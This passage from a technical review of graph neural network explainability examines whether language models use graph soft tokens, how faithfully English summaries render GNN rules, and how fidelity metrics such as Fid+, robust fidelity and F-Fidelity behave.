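GSPELL has an advantage over the other systems only if Llama can interpret the soft tokens. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, tested this ability in six systems that classify nodes by giving projected graph embeddings to a language model. GSPELL was not among them, but it has the same basic design.

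They kept the graph tokens the same and changed the instruction. One change was to reword it. Another was to ask for the least likely class instead of the most likely. In the most extreme test, they replaced the task with an irrelevant sentence about ducks planning a concert in a park. A system that understands its input should give the same answer to the reworded question, a different answer to the reversed one, and no class at all in reply to the sentence about ducks. The table gives the percentage of responses that met each test, averaged over datasets:

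| System | Original question | Reworded | Reversed | Ducks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 84.3 | 81.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| InstructGLM | 82.4 | 56.4 | 14.6 | invalid output |
| GOFA | 70.0 | 68.7 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GraphGPT | 54.0 | 44.1 | 47.6 | 82.4 |
| TEA-GLM | 47.5 | 35.7 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| GraphTranslator | 26.6 | 16.0 | 70.7 | 91.1 |

LLaGA and GOFA named a class in about 96% of their replies to the sentence about ducks. They seem to have learned a fixed link from tokens to classes, regardless of the question. The other four models lost 18% to 40% of their accuracy when the question was reworded but kept its meaning.

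In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues altered the edges around each node to mislead the classifier. An ordinary GNN's accuracy on PubMed fell from 81% to 24%. GraphGPT and TEA-GLM, which receive the target node's text as well as graph tokens, each lost less than half a percentage point. They apparently relied on the text and made little use of the graph. LLaGA, which receives only the graph tokens, fell from 92% to 60%.

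The tokens contained information about the graph. Nodes of the same class had similar tokens, and a GNN trained on the tokens could predict which nodes share an edge about as well as one trained on the original embeddings. The language models also gave the tokens some attention in every layer that Zhang and colleagues examined, but the models used the information inconsistently. Training on more varied instructions improved performance on the kinds of instruction it covered and generally reduced it on others.

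These findings apply to GSPELL only indirectly. The six systems learned from tasks with correct answers, so their tokens at least had to lead the language model to the right class. GSPELL's projector never learns from Llama's answers, so nothing in its training ensures that Llama can use the tokens. On the other hand, the printed GSPELL prompt contains no node text that Llama could use instead, but it does contain the predicted class, from which Llama could guess what the neighbours are.

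*On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) found a more extreme case in a system that answers questions using a graph. The graph tokens for 1,628 test questions were nearly identical. Replacing them with a fixed token had no clear effect on the answers, and replacing them with a token learned without any graph worked as well as the full system or better. The system also received the graph as text, which was evidently enough. Keeping the tokens distinct did not guarantee that the language model would use them.

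The same replacement would be an easy test of GSPELL. If Llama gives the same verdicts when every node has the same soft tokens, or when the nodes' tokens are shuffled, its verdicts don't depend on the embeddings. Baghershahi and colleagues varied the number of soft tokens and compared soft tokens with plain words, but don't report this test.

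## Translating a rule into English and asking readers to judge it

A GnnXemplar rule has two versions, a Python function and the language model's English summary of it. Armgaan and colleagues measured fidelity by running the function on test nodes, and reported 0.83 on TAGCora. They did not score the summary, which is the only version most users will read.

### The same rule in code and in English

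The simplified code for the Rule Learning class requires either a keyword or that more than 70% of direct neighbours and more than 50% of nodes two hops away belong to the class. The English summary printed under the code keeps this structure but replaces both thresholds with "a large majority".

Suppose a paper contains no keyword and has four direct neighbours and 20 papers two hops away. The GNN classifies three of the four (75%) and 11 of the 20 (55%) as Rule Learning. Both shares are above the thresholds, so the code returns true. A reader of the summary could easily answer no, because 55% is not a large majority. Pooling the two groups gives 14 of 24 papers (58%), which also leaves the answer unclear.

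The word "belong" is also ambiguous. The code counts the classes that the GNN predicts for the neighbours, while a reader would probably use the papers' real topics. The GNN is only 74% accurate on TAGCora, so the two counts can differ.

The keywords don't quite match either. The summary lists "inductive logic programming", "meta-knowledge" and "hypothesis space". The code also accepts "logic program", so a paper on ordinary logic programming qualifies. And it looks for "hypothesis space" only in lower case, so a title with "Hypothesis Space" in capitals doesn't count. The table gives four papers on which the code and a reader could disagree:

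| Paper | Code | Reader of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| No keyword; GNN puts 75% and 55% of neighbours in the class | yes | probably no |
| Mentions "logic programs"; no neighbours in the class | yes | no |
| Mentions "Hypothesis Space" in capitals only; no neighbours in the class | no | yes |
| No keyword; GNN puts 90% and 85% of neighbours in the class, but the real shares are 40% and 30% | yes | no, if the reader checks real topics |

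Armgaan and colleagues print a second summary of this rule, and applying it could give different answers again. The summary replaces "a large majority" with "predominantly", which 55% might satisfy. It also introduces the keywords with "such as", so a reader cannot tell which other words count.

Some of the other summaries are harder to apply. The one for Probabilistic Methods requires "at least 20–80%" of a paper's neighbours to be in the class. A paper with 50% passes if the threshold is 20% and fails if it is 80%. The translation probably merged the thresholds of several functions. For inactive users in the Questions dataset, the summary requires features "closely matching the exemplar node 11757". Readers can't apply this because the summary doesn't describe node 11757, the features are mostly averaged word embeddings, and "closely" has no threshold.

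The rest of that summary, which requires at least half of a user's immediate neighbours to be inactive, could still mislead readers. The GNN makes mistakes about those neighbours, so a reader who checked their real activity could reject users that the code accepts.

Translating a rule into English loses less information when the rule consists of small whole numbers. In the artificial BA-Shapes graph, a node at the base of a house has exactly one neighbour in the middle of the house and exactly one at the base, and the English summary gives both counts.

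An English translation can keep a rule's thresholds too. An accurate summary for Rule Learning could list every keyword and then add "or if the GNN also puts more than 70% of the paper's direct neighbours and more than 50% of the papers two hops away in this class". A program could fill in such a sentence from the code without a language model.

A loose translation could raise or lower fidelity. Suppose the code matches the GNN on 83% of nodes, and a reader's answers match the code's on 90%. The reader could then match the GNN on anywhere from 73% of nodes, if every disagreement with the code falls where the code matches the GNN, to 93%, if every disagreement falls where it doesn't. Finding the actual figure requires testing the text itself.

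### A round-trip check

Such a test starts from the English and works back to predictions:

1. A program selects test nodes, including some near the rule's thresholds and some that the GNN misclassifies.
2. A person or a fresh language model, which has not seen the code, receives the English summary and the data for each node, and predicts whether the GNN puts the node in the class.
3. A program compares the answers with the GNN's predictions, which gives the fidelity of the text. It also compares them with the code's output, which shows how much the translation changed.
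4. Other readers make the same predictions without the summary.

Suppose the code matches the GNN's predictions on 83 of 100 nodes, and readers match them on 76 with the English summary and 70 without it. Translating the code into English has then lowered agreement with the GNN by seven points, and the summary has raised readers' agreement by six.

Several recent studies include a comparison like the one in step 4. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether people and language models predict a model's behaviour better after reading its explanations. In *WeNLEX* (2026), a second model tries to reach a chest X-ray classifier's prediction from the explanation alone, from the image alone, and from both. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares a model trained with explanations to one trained without them.

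The comparison matters because a language model can often predict a classifier's output without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of several text classifiers. They chose the test cases so that each classifier was right on half of them, which means a language model that always gave the true class would score 0.5. With only the class names and a description of the task, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even a language model that predicted all of a classifier's correct outputs would also have to predict 40% of its wrong ones to score 0.7, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

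For three of the four language models tested, explanations added little to guessing from the text alone. The fourth showed the opposite pattern. The content of the explanation sometimes made no difference. In a test on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation linked "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another treated words about professors and scholarship as evidence against "dentist". Both led to an average score of 0.712. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where guessing from the text is harder.

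A test of the Rule Learning summary would have the same problem, because a language model can recognise a paper on rule learning from its abstract. If it identified every paper's true topic, it would match the GNN's prediction among the seven classes 74% of the time without reading any rule.

Hiding the class names doesn't solve this. When Poché and colleagues replaced them with labels such as "Class_0", an explanation that only named the real class scored best. It helped the language model decode the labels but contained no information about how the classifier works. The keyword "inductive logic programming" would give away the Rule Learning class in the same way. Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation that only names the class as a baseline and testing on more of the classifier's errors.

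A test of a GNN rule can also leave out the paper's text. The reader would see only whether each listed keyword occurs and what share of the neighbours the GNN puts in the class. A reader could still guess that a high share means yes, so the test needs nodes near the thresholds.

The fresh language model can also turn the English back into a function, as in the adaptation of *Evolving Explanations* suggested earlier. This takes less compute than asking about each node, and it exposes vague wording. If one model interprets "a large majority" as more than 50% and another as more than 60%, their functions disagree about the paper with shares of 75% and 55%. However, when the English says "keywords such as", the model may add terms from its own knowledge of rule learning. Scoring a function written from the class name alone would show how much of the score comes from that knowledge. Turning text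 into a function could also give a fidelity score to *GRAFT*'s rules, which exist only as text.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) checks translations from English into first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to AND, OR and NOT. Its baselines include round trips, in which a language model turns the formula back into English and compares the result with the original sentence. The prompt includes the instruction "do not repair it or add knowledge", which would also suit GnnXemplar's translation step. For a GNN rule, comparing outputs is more reliable than comparing wording, because two differently worded rules can accept the same nodes.

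### Scoring narratives against feature attributions

Methods for scoring written explanations are more developed for models that use tabular data than for graph neural networks. Explanations of tabular models usually start from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that assigns each feature a positive or negative contribution to a prediction. A program can then check whether the text is right about a feature's value, the sign of its contribution and its rank in importance.

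He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built this check into a loop. One language model writes up to ten sentences about the four most important features. Another extracts the rank, sign and value the text gives for each feature, and a simple program compares these with the SHAP table. The first model then corrects the errors. In one example about a student, the narrative gave a score of 5 instead of 4 for going out, reversed the effect of weekend drinking and swapped the ranks of two features. He and Martens tested five language models on five datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, reducing the number of narratives with errors by 90% after three rounds.

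Part of this check would work on GraphXAIN's narratives. For example, it would detect that the narrative for basketball player 57 leaves out the top-ranked feature. It could not verify signs, because GNNExplainer doesn't provide any.

The check would need to be stricter for translated rules, counting a missing threshold as an error. He and Martens allow the extracted value to be blank when the narrative doesn't give one, which makes sense for a short story about a prediction. But if blanks were allowed for rules too, the Rule Learning summary could pass with both of its thresholds missing.

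*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses the same three comparisons and warns that language models may reverse signs that seem counterintuitive. This would be especially harmful in an explanation of a GNN, since a surprising effect may be the fault the user is looking for. *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical predictions, measures coverage instead. Its narratives covered 94% of the total SHAP contributions, though a narrative can mention an important feature and still describe its effect wrongly. The narratives also scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP output itself.

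All these scores compare the text with SHAP, and He and Martens note that this approach assumes SHAP is faithful to the model. A perfect score shows only that the narrative describes the SHAP table correctly. GnnXemplar's summaries have an advantage because the fidelity of the code behind them has been measured, and a summary that matched the code exactly would have the same fidelity.

### Answering questions from a database

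A user with a specific question may not need a summary of the whole rule. In *GLARE*, Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) describe a system that answers questions about a large collection of formal explanations. They built it for image classifiers, whose explanations are combinations of objects that matter for a class such as "bedroom". A fine-tuned language model turns the user's question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. A program runs the query, and a second language model puts the result into English.

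This avoids some of the translation loss because the user sees figures taken directly from the database, along with example images, next to the English answer. But it now takes two translations, and either one can introduce errors.

The first translation is from the question to SQL. With Gemma 2 9B, the query returned the right result for 95.2% of 500 questions similar to the training data. On 300 questions that had unfamiliar wording or needed new kinds of query, this fell to 35%, although 99% of the queries still ran. When the model cannot write the right query, it tends to write the closest one it has learned. Vasu and Mangannavar call this "graceful degradation", but the user can then get a normal-looking answer to a different question.

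The second translation, from the result to English, has no score because the reported metrics only compare query results. In the paper's example, a user asks which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms, and the answer is that sculptures "most often appear with walls (80% of the time)". The 80% describes the classifier's explanations, not living rooms in general, because the database contains objects that matter to the classifier. The word "belong" causes the same confusion in the Rule Learning summary. The English answer also doesn't mention that the figure is based on only 15 images, since 12 images make up the 80%.

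GLARE's design could be adapted to GNN rules by storing each node's features, neighbour shares and rule results in a database. The English answers would still need a round-trip check.

### What readers preferred

The developers of GnnXemplar, GSPELL and GraphXAIN all asked people to judge their explanations:

| System | Who judged | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnnXemplar | 60 people with a computing or engineering background | text and subgraphs, in five questions | text chosen in 200 of 300 answers |
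| GSPELL | its own developers: one for Cora, four for Amazon | GSPELL and GNNExplainer on 10 tasks | GSPELL higher on seven of eight scales for Cora, three of eight for Amazon |
| GraphXAIN | 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners | GNNExplainer's output, a narrative, and both together | narrative significantly higher than GNNExplainer on four of eight scales |

The largest survey, GnnXemplar's, had 60 participants. Each question showed a text and a subgraph explaining the same class, and 45 participants chose text more often than subgraphs. The preference for text was weakest in a question where Armgaan and colleagues deliberately chose a small, simple subgraph: 36 participants chose the text and 24 chose the subgraph. This supports their view that people prefer text because large subgraphs are hard to read.

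To make the comparison fair, they removed all mention of node features from the texts, since the drawings could not show them. The participants therefore judged texts that described only graph structure, without keywords like those in the summary for Rule Learning. They also told participants that there were "no right or wrong answers", so the survey could not measure whether anyone understood the GNN correctly.

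GSPELL's ratings are much weaker evidence. Baghershahi and colleagues call the raters experts, but their appendix says that the raters were the authors themselves. They hid which method had produced each explanation, but the raters could probably guess from its size, since GNNExplainer's subgraphs average 18 nodes on Cora and GSPELL's average two. The appendix also lists the rated materials as subgraphs with the text of each node and doesn't mention Llama's sentences, so the ratings may not cover the prose.

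On Cora, GSPELL's average rating for trustworthiness was 3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for GNNExplainer. On Amazon, GSPELL averaged 3.05 and GNNExplainer 3.30. These differences are too small to mean much, since even the largest difference on each dataset is about one standard error if the ratings are treated as independent. Baghershahi and colleagues themselves warn that the explanations could lead to "over-trust".

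Cedro and Martens showed each participant six examples, with three forms of explanation for each of two prediction tasks. The participants rated their agreement with eight statements on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the narratives significantly higher than GNNExplainer's output for being understandable (4.3 against 3.3), satisfying, convincing and suitable for communicating predictions to others. The increase in trust was not significant. The two together scored significantly higher than GNNExplainer's output alone on all eight statements, and 19 of the 20 participants called narratives a useful addition.

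One of the eight statements was about confidence in the prediction, and its rating rose from 3.0 to 3.9 when participants saw both. Higher confidence is an improvement only if it is warranted. A narrative that gives good reasons for a wrong prediction could raise the rating just as much.

### Why ratings don't measure faithfulness

These results are evidence of plausibility. They show that many technically trained people find text clearer or more convincing than a subgraph, which matters because an explanation must be readable to be useful. But the participants could not see the GNN's computation, so their ratings cannot show whether the explanations describe it.

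Readers can even find a text more plausible when they can see that it is less accurate. In October 2025, Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, compared fixed templates with answers written by a language model. Nine experts and 11 laypeople read dialogues about loan and diabetes predictions, together with the explanation data behind each answer. The table gives their average ratings out of 5:

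| Rating | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP answers only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

The experts rated the language model's answers as more plausible but less correct. The laypeople saw no significant difference in correctness, and they preferred the language model's answers even for SHAP, where the experts found the most errors. Many of these errors came from a chart whose direction the researchers had reversed to make it easier for people to read. The language model sometimes used the usual interpretation and got the signs wrong.

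The study is small, and the experts' agreement on factual correctness was barely above chance, so the exact ratings are uncertain. The templates were also less polished, which may have strengthened the preference for the language model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) supports the same distinction with a different test. When a language model rewrote the most important piece of evidence as fluent text, the rewritten text improved predictions of the explained model's answers only very slightly.

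A survey like GnnXemplar's could test understanding with little extra work. Before choosing a format, participants could use each explanation to predict the GNN's class for a few nodes. Some participants could receive an altered text, for example with the 70% threshold changed to 30%. If they rated it as highly as the original but predicted the GNN's classes less accurately, this would show that a high rating doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation.

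## Measuring how often the explanation agrees with the model

GnnXemplar's rules have a fidelity of 0.84 on ogbn-arxiv, a network of papers in 40 classes. That figure doesn't show whether the rules miss papers that the GNN puts in a class or accept papers that it doesn't. It would also change if the test included a different share of papers from outside the class. Subgraphs are harder to score than rules because scoring them means running the GNN on graphs with parts missing.

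### Scoring a rule

For a single class, every case falls into one of four groups. Both the rule and the GNN put it in the class (a true positive, TP), only the rule does (a false positive, FP), only the GNN does (a false negative, FN), or neither does (a true negative, TN). The usual measures are:

fidelity = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

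Precision and recall normally compare predictions with true labels. Here the GNN's predictions take the place of the labels. The toy network from the first section puts papers A, B and C in "machine learning", and three simple rules for that class score as follows:

| Rule | Papers it accepts | Fidelity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own count is at least 4 | A, C | 4/5 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
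| At least two neighbours | A, B, C, D | 4/5 | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 |
| Always true | all five | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/3 | 0.75 |

The first two rules have the same fidelity, but one has low recall and the other has low precision. If the class were "fraudulent account", the rule with low recall would leave some flagged accounts unexplained, while the rule with low precision would describe accounts that the GNN never flagged. Because F1 ignores true negatives and the class is large, the rule that is always true scores as high as 0.75.

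### When no rule fires, or several do

Scoring each class separately hides a problem that appears when someone uses all the rules together. Suppose the toy network has one rule per class. A paper is labelled "machine learning" if its own count is at least 4, and "other" if it has exactly two neighbours.

| Paper | Network | Rules that fire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | machine learning | both | ambiguous |
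| B | machine learning | other | wrong |
| C | machine learning | machine learning | right |
| D | other | other | right |
| E | other | neither | uncovered |

Counting A and E as errors, as data-grounded fidelity does, gives 2/5. Treating them as abstentions gives 2/3 on the papers that the rules decide, but this score means little without the fact that the rules decide only 3/5 of the papers. Testing the "machine learning" rule first and using "other" as the default gives 4/5. This is legitimate if readers know the order and the default, but the only reason it gives for E's class is that nothing else applied.

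The same two rules can therefore score from 0.4 to 0.8. Armgaan and colleagues don't report how many nodes satisfy the rules for more than one class or for no class.

### Class balance in GnnXemplar's results

If a share π of the test nodes are positives (nodes that the GNN puts in the class), then:

fidelity = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of nodes outside the class that the rule wrongly accepts. It follows from the precision and recall:

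false-positive rate = π / (1 − π) × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

We can therefore estimate π from precision, recall and fidelity. On ogbn-arxiv, Armgaan and colleagues report a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.67. If half the test nodes are positives, the false-positive rate is 0.67 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.7%, and the fidelity should be 0.83, close to the reported 0.84. If the classes instead had their natural shares, 1/40 on average, the same precision and recall would imply a fidelity of 0.99.

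The table shows this calculation for all eight graphs. The last column uses the average class share, which is one divided by the number of classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Precision | Recall | Reported fidelity | Expected with half positives | Expected with natural shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora | 7 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
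| WikiCS | 10 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 40 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Amazon-ratings | 5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| BA-Shapes | 4 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Minesweeper | 2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Questions | 2 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Assuming that half the nodes are positives fits every graph with more than two classes to within about 0.01, while assuming the natural class shares fits none of them. GNNInterpreter's rule for Citeseer is further evidence for half positives, because it accepts every test node and has a precision of 0.50. Graphs with two classes can't distinguish between the assumptions, because two shares that add up to 1 always average one half. The fit is worse for the Questions graph than for the others, perhaps because its classes are so unequal.

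This is an inference from rounded averages, since the paper doesn't state the class balance of the nodes used to score the rules. It mentions standard splits "preserving class balance", which would suggest that the classes keep their natural proportions, but this phrase probably describes the data for training the GNNs. The published code should show which balance was used for scoring.

Using a test set that is half positives is reasonable. If a class has 2.5% of the nodes, a sample of 10,000 has 250 positives, and a rule that rejects every node would have a fidelity of 0.975, compared with 0.50 on the half-positive test. However, the reported precision doesn't carry over to the full graph. If the test's negatives were a random sample of the nodes outside the class, GnnXemplar's rule would accept about 168 of the 250 positives and 66 of the 9,750 negatives, giving a precision of 168 / 234,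 or about 0.7. Because the published figures are rounded, the precision could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.84. The rule would also miss 82 of the 250 positives, so about a third of the class matches no rule for that class.

Using all 40 rules together would make the results worse. Each paper could satisfy any of the 39 rules for the wrong classes, with a probability of about 0.7% for each rule. If these errors were independent, about 23% of papers would satisfy at least one wrong rule, and only 0.67 × 0.77, or about half, would satisfy the right rule and no other. The true share could be higher if the errors are concentrated in a few confusing papers, but it can't exceed the recall of 0.67 for an average class. The fidelity of 0.84 therefore doesn't mean that the rules identify the GNN's class for 84% of papers.

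### Scoring a subgraph

A subgraph has no output to compare with the GNN's, so the tests run the GNN again on altered graphs. For an explanation subgraph S, the basic measures are:

sufficiency = (cases where the GNN gives the same class on S alone) / (all cases)

comprehensiveness = (cases where the GNN gives a different class without S) / (all cases)

size = average number of nodes or edges in S

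The fidelity scores for GSPELL in an earlier section are sufficiency scores. In the toy graph, paper B (count 2, with neighbours A at 4 and C at 6) has a value of 3.5, above the threshold of 3. The table shows tests of several explanations of this prediction, where the mean of no neighbours counts as 0.

| Explanation | Value on S alone | Value without S | Sufficient? | Comprehensive? | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
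| B–C | 4 | 3 | yes | no | 1 |
| A–B | 3 | 4 | yes | no | 1 |
| A–B and B–C | 3.5 | 1 | yes | yes | 2 |
| No edges | 1 | 3.5 | no | no | 0 |
| Whole graph | 3.5 | 1 | yes | yes | 5 |

Apart from the whole graph, only the explanation with both edges passes both tests. If we ignored size, the whole graph would look like a perfect explanation.

Many papers use probabilities instead of classes. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) defines Fid+ as the average drop in the probability of the class after removing S, and Fid− as the drop when only S remains. A good explanation has a high Fid+ and a low Fid−. *QGShap* (2025) swaps the two names. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes Fid+ first as the effect of removing the important parts,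 then as how well those parts preserve the prediction.

This confusion can change how good an explainer appears. The characterization score is the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. If removing S lowers the probability by 0.4 and keeping only S lowers it by 0.1, the score with equal weights is 0.55. Swapping the names lowers the score to 0.17. A paper should therefore include its formulas.

Probabilities can reveal changes that classes hide. Suppose the GNN gives a class a probability of 0.9 on the full graph and 0.6 on S alone, with the rest going to one other class. The predicted class is the same, so the explanation counts as sufficient. *Quantifying Explanation Quality* also gives a measure called unfaithfulness:

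unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23, which gives an unfaithfulness of 0.20, where 0 would be a perfect match.

Some formulas use the true label where this report's definitions use the GNN's prediction. For example, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) defines Fid+ as the drop in accuracy after removing S. The difference matters when the GNN is wrong. The toy network classifies paper D as "other", although its true label is "machine learning". Removing the edge D–E raises D's value from 2 to 3 and corrects its class, so this edge explains the error well. But accuracy rises from 0 to 1, so the accuracy-based Fid+ is 0 − 1 = −1, the lowest possible score. When explanations are used to find a network's faults, it is better to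 measure changes in its predictions.

### What removing an edge means

There are two ways to take an edge out of a GNN's computation. One is to delete it from the graph, so that the network recomputes everything that depends on the number of neighbours. The other is to leave the edge in place but set its message to zero. The two give opposite verdicts on the edge B–C:

| Test | Delete the other edge or this one | Silence its message instead |
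|---|---|---|
| Only B–C remains | (2 + 6) / 2 = 4: machine learning | (2 + (0 + 6) / 2) / 2 = 2.5: other |
| Only A–B remains | (2 + 4) / 2 = 3: machine learning | (2 + (4 + 0) / 2) / 2 = 2: other |

B–C is sufficient but not comprehensive with deletion, and comprehensive but not sufficient with silencing. The results differ because the toy network takes a mean, and a silenced neighbour still counts in the denominator.

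Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) prove in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that the two methods agree for GIN, a common kind of GNN that adds up its neighbours' messages without rescaling them. The methods can disagree for GCN, which scales messages by the number of neighbours, and for GATv2, which gives neighbours weights that add up to 1.

They tested how much this matters on nine graph classification datasets. For each trained network, they ranked the edges twice with the same method, once using deletion and once using silencing. They then removed the top 10% to 50% of edges in each ranking, again in both ways, and measured how far the GNN's score for its predicted class fell. The GIN networks gave the same results either way, as the proof requires. In 10 of the 11 pairings of a dataset with GCN or GATv2, the relative scores of the two rankings depended on how the test removed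 edges. In nine, each ranking did better when the test removed edges the same way the ranking method had.

A comparison of two explainers can therefore favour the one that uses the same definition of removal as the evaluation. Di Mauro and colleagues don't call either definition correct. Deletion suits questions about the data, such as whether the GNN would flag an account if a transfer had never taken place, while silencing suits questions about the GNN itself, such as whether it used the message passed along that transfer's edge.

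Other details of the test also changed how many combinations showed the effect. It appeared in nine of the 11, instead of ten, when the test compared the predicted class's score with those of the other classes. It appeared in all 11 when the test treated the two directions of an edge as one unit.

### Why cut graphs mislead

Both kinds of removal can give the GNN an input unlike anything in its training data. In MUTAG, the usual explanation for a mutagenic molecule is the NO₂ group, which has only two edges. The GNN was trained on whole molecules, so its training doesn't determine how it should classify two edges on their own. *GInX-Eval* (2023) shows a GNN classifying the explanation subgraphs of a toxic molecule as non-toxic. This would lower the explanation's score on a sufficiency test, even if the GNN relies on those atoms in the whole molecule.

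Comprehensiveness has the same problem. Removing part of the input can change a prediction because the input is damaged, as well as because the missing part was important. Paper A uses the word four times, and so do its neighbours on average, which gives it a value of 4. If A's citations are removed and the program counts the missing mean as 0, the value falls to (4 + 0) / 2 = 2 and the class changes. If the program uses A's own count instead, the value stays at 4 and the class doesn't change. This choice never affected predictions on the full toy graph, where every paper has a neighbour, but it determines whether A's citations appear to matter.

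One response is to retrain the GNN on cut graphs so that such graphs become familiar to it. ROAR does this for images, using each explainer's output to choose what to cut, and *GInX-Eval* adapts the idea to graphs. But the retrained network isn't the one that needs explaining. It can also learn to recognise the class from what was cut, for example if an explainer always removes a ring from one class of molecules and a chain from the other.

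### Robust fidelity

Zheng and colleagues keep the original GNN and remove fewer edges at a time. Robust Fid+ removes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁, instead of removing them all. Robust Fid− keeps the explanation and also keeps each remaining edge with probability α₂. Both measures average the results over many random removals. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the original measures. The experiments used an α₁ of 0.1, an α₂ of 0.9 and 50 random removals. If an explanation consists of 10 bonds in a molecule, the original Fid+ removes all 10, while the robust version with these settings removes one on average.

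To compare the measures, they used datasets in which a known pattern determines the label. They damaged the correct explanation by removing some of its edges and adding others, then checked whether each measure got worse as the damage increased. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the amount of damage. The ideal is −1 for Fid+ and 1 for Fid−.

| GNN and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
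|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

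The original Fid+ moved in the wrong direction in half the cases. The robust version's correlation was almost perfect in seven of the eight cases and exactly reversed in the other, GIN on Tree-Grid. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this GNN generalises poorly. Each correlation seems to compare only six levels of damage, each averaged over ten explanations, so the near-perfect figures don't show that the measure can reliably rank two individual explanations.

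The test also assumes that the GNN relies on the pattern that determines the label. If the GNN has learned a shortcut instead, the correct explanation is different. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the whole graph still gets the best robust fidelity score, because the metric doesn't penalize large explanations.

Small cuts can make comprehensiveness misleadingly low when an explanation contains redundant parts. For paper B, the explanation with both edges is comprehensive, because deleting both changes the class. With α₁ at 0.1, 81% of the random cuts remove neither edge and 18% remove only one, which leaves the class unchanged. Only 1% remove both, so comprehensiveness falls from 1 to 0.01. Averaging probabilities instead of classes would reduce this effect, but a low score could still mean that the explanation is redundant rather than wrong.

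### F-Fidelity

*F-Fidelity*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, combines small cuts with extra training. It makes a copy of the model and trains it further on inputs with up to a share β of their elements missing at random. The test then removes random parts of the explanation from the copy's input, but never more than the copy has learned to handle:

share of explanation removed = min( α, β × input size / explanation size )

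By default, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, so the test removes half of the explanation, up to a limit of 10% of the input. For an input of 1,000 elements and an explanation of 400, half of the explanation would be 200 elements, but the limit reduces this to 100, a quarter of the explanation. The extra training removes elements at random, so the pattern of removed elements can't reveal the class, and one copy of the model trained this way can be used for every explainer. Comparing two explainers on a set of images took 4,026 seconds, versus 7,378 seconds with ROAR.

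Zheng and colleagues tested the method by adding increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation and checking whether Fid+ fell as the noise increased. The ideal correlation between Fid+ and the noise level was −1. For one image explainer, it was 0.81 for ordinary Fid+, 0.99 for ROAR, 0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity, so ordinary Fid+ and ROAR ranked the explanations in nearly the reverse of the correct order. On text, ordinary fidelity did about as well as the newer measures.

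The difference seems to come from how well the models tolerate missing parts of their input. With 10% of the pixels missing, the accuracy of an image classifier fell from 73% to 42%, while its copy stayed at 73%. A text classifier lost less than three points without any extra training. A similar check would take little compute for a GNN. If deleting a random 10% of edges barely affects its predictions, cuts of that size are probably safe to use in a test.

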